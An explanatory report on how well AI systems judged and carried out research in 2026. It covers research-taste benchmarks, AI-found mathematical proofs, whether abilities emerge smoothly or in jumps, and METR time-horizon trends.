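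Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. That score may overstate its ability, because with only 92 pairs, the best of 19 models choosing for irrelevant reasons would score about 60% by luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and by the same amount when it had to score the proposals one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so broad ability doesn't guarantee good judgement of proposals.

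Both the models and the researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models did so anyway, which biased their judgments. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. When the models couldn't see the question, their accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Many models also changed their preferences when the proposals appeared in the opposite order.

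The 77% figure makes the human standard look more reliable than it is. Before discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Most of the pairs also come from different questions, so Baig and colleagues often had to compare one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. Where someone else had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covers only 50 pairs. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals by themselves, or six minutes per proposal, which is less time than a laboratory would take to decide how to spend several months. A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

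*TastyBench* judged ideas by citations instead of expert opinion. It ranked 38 early-2024 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Models then read short descriptions of the ideas, without results, and chose between pairs of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 predicted the ranking about equally badly, even when told to predict citations. Those models date from 2025, and no human researchers took the test, so the results don't show how good current models are or whether people would do better. The test also left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, which might have been the easiest to reject.

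### What judgement is worth

The difference between 60% and 77% may not sound large, but it matters a great deal when a laboratory has many ideas to choose from. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with quality. A judge with ρ = 0 is guessing, and one with ρ = 1 is perfect. If the scores are also normally distributed, the chance of ranking two randomly chosen ideas correctly is

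1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 60% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.31, and 77% implies about 0.75.

The best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea. A laboratory that picks the judge's favourite gets ρ times that gain, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the ideas' actual quality.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with quality | Gain from picking the favourite of 100 ideas |
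|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% (Fable 5) | 0.31 | 0.8 standard deviations |
| 69% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 77% (experts) | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.5 |

An expert choosing from four ideas would do about as well as Fable 5 choosing from 100. Fable 5 would need about a billion ideas to match an expert choosing from 100. AI can write proposals very cheaply, but that makes up for weak judgement only if a laboratory can test many of them.

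The benefit grows gradually with accuracy, as it does when a judge is used as a filter. Between guessing and the experts' level, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.07 standard deviations to the quality of the chosen idea. A jump in usefulness would need something else, such as a minimum quality below which an idea isn't worth any computing power.

These figures wrongly treat the experts' labels as true quality. If two experts agree only because each has a noisy view of the same underlying quality, an expert's correlation with that quality is about 0.87 rather than 0.75, and Fable 5's rises to about 0.36. If the experts share the same mistakes, all the correlations are too high, and the Stanford studies found that experts' opinions of ideas before execution predicted results poorly. The figures are also inflated because the formula assumes random pairs, while *TASTE* kept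 only those in which one researcher saw a clear difference. Among strongly confident judgements on proposals for the same question, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement between researchers from 68% to 83%. Both the experts and the models would probably do worse on random pairs.

### Results with a score and without one

AI does much better when it can measure its progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured whether the behaviour became less common without much loss of general ability. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the behaviours and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However,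 people had chosen the behaviours and the benchmarks, and an agent with a benchmark can discard methods that don't work.

*TasteVal* found something similar, with stronger human competition. It recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight problems, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. The models and experts only chose and interpreted the experiments, while the same AI programmer wrote all the code. To reach the same results, the best experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5, though with so few problems the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. An average AI attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

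Opus 5.5 therefore appears to be better than these experts at choosing experiments when someone else sets the problem and provides a fast, reliable score. But AI is still uneven in some of these skills. In the attempts that *TasteVal* examined closely, the best human experts first measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for progress.

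AI has done less well on work that has no clear-cut score. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the output as it would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported about 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability.

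None of the six models in the November test met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it harder for them to improve by checking their own work. Work that someone still has to check and fix may save little time, so a modest improvement could make the models much more useful.

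The AI Scientist, a system described in *Nature* in March 2026, attempts the whole research process, from generating an idea to writing the paper. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough to be accepted. Workshops are less selective than the conferences that host them, and reviewers judge the experiments and writing as well as the idea. The result shows that a system can complete a modest project by itself, but it doesn't show whether the system can choose an important one.

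### Why a score makes such a difference

A model doesn't need very good judgement at the start if its ideas can be scored, because it can easily try many and keep whichever work best, as in Si and colleagues' search. This also helps in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject bad attempts. *TASTE* instead requires the model to judge each pair from the text alone, with no feedback to correct a mistake. Epoch's tasks allow more attempts, but a model that rates its own work above something better can't identify when another attempt is needed.

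Part of the contrast comes from how the tests work. A model can beat every human expert on a problem with a score, but if the score measures agreement with experts, a model with better taste would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong. A low score on *TASTE* is therefore weaker evidence of bad taste than a failed experiment would be. The scoring method can't explain Epoch's results so easily, because Epoch's staff could see specific faults in the finished work.

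*TasteVal* provides the most direct evidence because it tested the same models on the same problems with and without a score. On four of the problems, it hid the scoring method and told the models only that one existed.

| Model | Efficiency with the score | Efficiency without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12× | 0.54× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14× | 0.06× |

Hiding the score cut both models' efficiency by roughly half, though with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. The figures are relative to the best human experts, who always had the score, so they don't show how well people would do without it. In almost every run without the score, the models built their own test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. The newer Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would look like and found public datasets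 to match. Working out how to measure progress is part of research taste, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at it, but researchers had still told it which problem to solve.

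## What do AI's mathematical discoveries show?

Unlike most research, mathematical work can be graded almost perfectly, because a computer can check a proof from beginning to end. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### What a proof checker rewards

A mathematician or a model can write a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. This provides a verifiable reward of 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 if it doesn't. Checking takes little compute, gives the same result every time and, unless the checker has a bug, never accepts an invalid proof.

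Avoiding false alarms matters most when successes are rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real successes. A proof checker doesn't accept wrong proofs, so if a model makes a million attempts and only one passes, researchers can trust that one.

A checker also lets a model build a long argument out of parts. Suppose a proof needs 20 intermediate results, or lemmas, and the model has a 10% chance of proving each one on any attempt. If the model could check only the finished proof, it would have to get all 20 lemmas right at once, which would happen once in 10²⁰ attempts. If it could check each lemma separately, it would need about ten attempts per lemma, or 200 in all.

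This example assumes that the model already has the list of 20 lemmas to prove. A checker can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it is useful or interesting, so it gives no reward for choosing a good problem, inventing a helpful definition or proposing a conjecture. It would have given no reward for proposing the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain puzzles are, which guided a large part of computer science for 27 years and then turned out to be false.

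The reward itself has one loophole. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist William Gasarch (2026) worries less about bugs in Lean than about people mistranslating a theorem into Lean, so that the computer verifies a different statement from the one they meant. Someone still has to check the Lean statement, though that is much less work than checking the proof.

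### From competitions to famous problems

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. That was enough for a gold medal, but the organisers already knew the answers. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved, more or less by itself, one of the many open problems left by Paul Erdős. Some of these problems are hard, while others had received little attention.

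The Navier–Stokes result followed in September, and on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had listed three proofs as withdrawn and 14 as repaired.

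*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) puts the average computation at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost up to about $11,000 including the failures, not much more than one expert's attempt at a problem in *TasteVal*.

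An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers, followed in November. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how an internal model found a counterexample and a proof checker confirmed it.

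### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem called 3-SAT can be described with a row of n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the number of steps grows exponentially for every method. Their hypothesis is that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps.

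In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that refute it. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's takes time

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

where the O hides a constant. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c that Impagliazzo and Paturi could have chosen. It shrinks very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1, the fraction would be 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ switches and still 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶.

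The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and rules, far more than the 2²⁶⁶ or so atoms in the observable universe. Szeider also confirmed that the Lean version states the intended theorem, with a slightly weaker bound. The result's value is theoretical. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and that those arguments have now lost their support, although their conclusions may still be true.

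People contributed very little to the discovery itself. According to the provenance note to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens, or about a hundred novels' worth of text, with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. In their listing for the paper, the researchers describe the text as primarily AI-generated and say that people understand "some parts".

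Understanding the proof took more human work. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to check and explain it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. The Chinese science reporter Xu (2026) writes in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation. Experts could absorb and improve the main idea quickly once they had it, but for 27 years they had lacked the idea, or a reason to look for one. Researchers who depended on the hypothesis may have seen little point in spending years trying to refute it, whereas a failed attempt by a model uses only some computing time.

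### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The proof covers a fluid under a smooth outside force, as Live Science explained in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

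It is harder to say where the idea for the Navier–Stokes answer came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of what happened next. On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes and had an answer in 88 hours. Translating the answer into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Gasarch cites press reports that the work cost around $15 million.

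Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, some of which he had typed into Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of Codex had helped improve its models. OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, and no public evidence shows that they did.

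How much such a leak would matter depends on what leaked. In the guessing game of *Priced Guidance*, a rumour that the problem had been solved would count as only about one bit of help, so the model would still get nearly all of the credit for the idea. It would get less if the leak described the method.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the flow can break down with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The announcement appeared on Tao's blog, and both proofs have versions that a computer can check. AI helped a great deal, but people chose the direction and pursued it for more than a year. Their work is a better example of how mathematicians and AI collaborate than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is much clearer evidence of what AI can do alone.

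### How original the proofs are

Many of the proofs combine known ideas. The October release includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody could previously rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That would count as "composed" in *TasteVal*'s classes.

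Another result concerns how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model has since shown that five are not enough either. It proved that any valid five-colouring would imply a more orderly kind of colouring, and then that this kind can't exist. Gasarch, in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), had assumed that the model searched for a bigger network. Mathematicians had studied orderly colourings before, but had not used them to settle the question for all colourings.

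The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems, seems to go further. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, told her husband that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", in messages he quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). This was a first impression, as she had only just begun to read the paper, but she is well placed to recognise a familiar construction. Gasarch still thinks that AI is combining known ideas and that current language models probably can't produce new ones. He also jokes about how mathematicians supposedly differ from AI, and the distinction is hard to maintain because so much human mathematics also combines known ideas.

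### A jump or a steep trend

AI's discoveries surprised experts on particular problems. In January 2026, Gasarch thought the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released its proof that October. Human researchers had been making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

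A benchmark gives a steadier measure than famous problems. FrontierMath, built by Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard problems with known answers. Its launch paper in November 2024 reported that leading models solved under 2% of them. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers and about 15% in the hardest. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters, but had predicted only 32% by the end of 2026.

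Percentages make steady progress look uneven, because a score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100. A common remedy is to convert each score into odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed. If the odds double at regular intervals, a score takes as long to climb from 2% to 12% as from 50% to 87%. Someone who expects the same number of extra points each year will predict far too little progress while scores are low.

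| Period | Odds at the start | Odds at the end | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to December 2025 | 1 to 49 | 2 to 3 | 2.6 months |
| December 2025 to September 2026, starting from the easier tiers | 2 to 3 | 16 to 1 | 2.0 months |
| December 2025 to September 2026, starting from the hardest tier | 3 to 17 | 16 to 1 | 1.4 months |

Progress sped up in 2026 on either comparison. But even at the earlier pace, models would have reached 94% only three to eight months later than they did. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of well under a year, compared with four years for the jump in chess ratings in 2008. Data from three dates can't rule out a sudden leap between two models, and OpenAI described the model behind its autumn results as a "step change". Still, measured ability looks much more like a steep trend than a jump.

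AI's mathematical results arrived abruptly, and its usefulness to mathematics jumped with them, but its underlying ability probably rose steadily. A model that gets most of the way to a proof produces nothing to publish. Open problems are also the ones that people have failed to solve, so many of them are just too hard for the best mathematicians. Once a model passes that level, it can take only months to solve problems that accumulated over decades.

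### Two readings

Blind search can't explain the October results, which is evidence against the view that original ideas follow once checking is easy. If a proof takes 20 successive choices among ten plausible directions, there are 10²⁰ routes, and a model that thinks for three hours can explore almost none of them. It must be able to recognize promising directions, which is a form of research taste. In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents also had to evaluate their own informal arguments, because the formal check in Lean came after they had reached their answer.

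Alternatively, the success may depend on having a way to check results, which most research lacks. Even an informal proof is easier to check than an idea for training a language model, because a careful reader can find a gap in the proof without running an experiment. If the models learned their judgement from problems with checkable answers, that judgement may work only on such problems. More than 90% of OpenAI's 4,000 attempts produced nothing it chose to release, and researchers in a field without a good check would struggle to tell the rest from the failures.

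The papers offer some support for this second reading. Lean checks an argument's logic, not how well it is explained, and the models that found these proofs explained them badly. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. However, Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one, so OpenAI may have put little effort into the writing. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and leaves it to experts to make sense of them.

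Both readings are compatible with everything that happened inside mathematics. They differ over whether the judgement carries over to fields without a checker, where there is little evidence. In theoretical physics, von Hippel challenged AI companies to carry out an extremely long calculation about colliding particles, and Claude did it within a month (*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, 2026). But von Hippel had deliberately chosen a task that physicists knew how to do in principle, so it tested endurance more than the ability to come up with ideas. In biology, thousands of OpenAI's agents took 32 minutes to analyse existing data on millions of mouse brain cells. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes the output as possible mechanisms for scientists to test, and their value depends on experiments that take much longer than the analysis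 did. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) found that 68% of the scientists it studied used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This is evidence that they find it helpful, but not that the ideas succeed.

Results from the same models suggest that skill in mathematics has so far transferred only weakly to other research. Buckmaster and Alpöge relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol when they used Codex, yet that model scored near chance at choosing between safety proposals in *TASTE*. GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours, but it fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on ordinary research tasks. The unreleased models that found the autumn's proofs may do better on such tests.

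## Do trained abilities appear smoothly or in jumps?

FrontierMath scores have followed a steep trend, but a benchmark score is an average over many problems, so it can rise smoothly even if each underlying ability arrives suddenly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often abilities do arrive suddenly.

### All-or-nothing scores

In 2022, Jason Wei and his colleagues catalogued 137 abilities of language models they called "emergent". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples. An ability counts as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this as the most common definition in academic work. On a chart, scores stay close to the level of random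 guessing until models reach a certain size, then climb well above that level.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains, they argued that performance changes smoothly and predictably under a continuous score, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the mechanism in a formula. If Z is the quality of an answer and τ is the pass mark, a pass-or-fail benchmark reports only

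P(Z > τ)

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer needs a score of 3 to pass. If average quality starts at 0 and rises by one point with every tenfold increase in computation, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. Someone who saw only the first two results would probably conclude that models can't do the task.

Long tasks have the same property if every step has to succeed.

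| Reliability of each step | Average number of correct steps out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are correct | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 19.98 | 98% | 693 |

When reliability rises from 90% to 99%, the model gets fewer than two extra steps right but finishes almost seven times as many tasks. This is a jump in usefulness, since a half-finished task may be worth nothing, but anyone who measures the individual steps can predict it. The last column shows that halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage. Steady percentage reductions in the error rate therefore produce exponential growth in task length.

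### Jumps that survive a smooth score

Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also describes a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss, or error in predicting text, instead of their size. On some tasks, performance rose sharply only when the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes during training in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary.

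Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute some of these jumps to chance. They trained small models of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points for each size. When tested on 40-digit numbers, the models at many sizes split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they would tend to see the switch and miss the gradual change. On a similar counting task, performance jumped sharply in one series of models and followed a nearly straight line in another, although both had the same data and settings.

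The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. Across the whole population of runs, highly successful ones also appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, which suggests that learning the method requires a minimum capacity. The models had to be considerably larger before most runs succeeded.

The same split appeared in a real language model with half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset its final attention layer and output layer at random, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most models scored near zero. With 10%, some still scored near zero while others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20% questions, all the models scored around 25% or higher. Most of them had gained only the ability to answer in the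 required format, but each model either had that ability or lacked it.

A leading laboratory can't train its largest model 80 times. If the chance of acquiring a research skill rose over four generations of models, from 10% to 30%, 60% and then 90%, the laboratory would still see a model without the skill followed by a model with it. A rival with the same computing power might get the skill a generation earlier by luck. Nobody knows how often this happens in the largest models. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 catalogued abilities still lack a test for an internal mechanism that would explain them.

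### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning can also make progress stall and then speed up suddenly. Under GRPO, the algorithm that Si and colleagues used, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The table shows how often a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success.

| Success rate of a single attempt | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
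| 0.5% | 27% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 96% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model learns nothing from 94% of its groups. Each success makes the next one more likely, so learning speeds up. In a simplified version of GRPO, a single number determines the success rate, and each update changes that number by the average amount that such groups would produce. If a run takes 1,000 updates to go from a 0.1% success rate to 90%, it takes about 810 to reach 1%, about 95 more to reach 5%, and about 95 more to reach 90%.

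A small difference between base models can therefore become a large one after training. In the roughly 190 updates that would take one model from 1% to 90%, a model that started at 0.1% would reach only 0.13%. Yet before training, both would most likely score zero on a test of 50 questions. A laboratory that had seen the method fail on one base model could be surprised when it worked on the next.

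In the narrow experiments by Cheng and colleagues and in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, whether training taught the models anything new depended on what they could already do, which supports part of this account. But the long flat stretch followed by a sudden climb comes from the simplified calculation. Developers can also shorten the flat stretch by starting with easier problems, giving partial credit or using larger groups of attempts. With 4,096 attempts in a group, a model with a 0.1% success rate has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

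Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025, so that year is a rough test of whether trained abilities appear in jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that this expansion would bring very fast progress, such as models that could handle eight-hour programming tasks by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps. One possible reason is that companies train models on many kinds of task. If ability at each kind jumps at a different time, the average still rises smoothly.

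### Trends across many tasks

The best-known chart of such an average comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than people do, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can check the results.

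Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for recent models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 37 benchmarks on one scale, has also risen faster since early 2024. Both series show a change in slope, which can be explained without a large jump.

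The chain of 20 steps explains only part of how models perform on METR's tasks. If random slips caused all the failures, and slips were equally likely in every hour of work, a model's horizon at 80% reliability would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizons were about one hour at 80% and 14 hours at 50%. METR also found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures are therefore not random slips, and the model seems to lack something that particular tasks require.

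Equal proportional increases in the horizon don't always mean equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in ability could look like a leap if it moved a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

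Estimates of how fast METR's time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift the whole curve up or down without creating a jump.

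### The step at Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of about four months.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

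- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the public index.
- Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.
- The model had learned general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own errors.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress was now about three times as fast.

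Todd favoured the first two explanations, partly because researchers' productivity had probably risen too little for the fourth to account for the step. If extra computation caused the step, the model came early but could still lie on the old trend when plotted against effective compute. If general skills caused it, then what training produces has really changed, and the change might continue. A reader of Todd's post doubted this, because a junior programmer who can handle a task of several weeks can't necessarily guide a project that takes years.

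External estimates put Mythos on trend on the public ECI, but another reader pointed out that they were converted from Anthropic's own figures, so they are not independent evidence against a jump. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend. That fits with Mythos being stronger because it was larger, though it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

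Later data suggest that there may have been both a jump and a faster trend after it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay re-plotted the index of Anthropic's internal models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Just a jump at Mythos didn't fit the data, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted well. dprkay also considered that the pattern might be noise, because there were so few models and the error bars were large.

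Todd had hoped METR's time horizons would help settle the matter. From the correlation between the two measures, he expected Mythos to reach about 40 hours at 50% reliability and six hours at 80%. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, but only to 31. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had already described the problem of measuring Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, that interval covers about a year of progress, so a step of four months' progress would easily fit inside it.

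### Harder to measure

METR extended its tests that November to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, the human times for the new tests are mostly estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on every task is expensive and some may not finish.

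Work that calls for judgement is harder still to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI and METR's staff scored them. The staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A smooth rise in quality towards the threshold for usefulness would produce this pattern. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks that call for judgement, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

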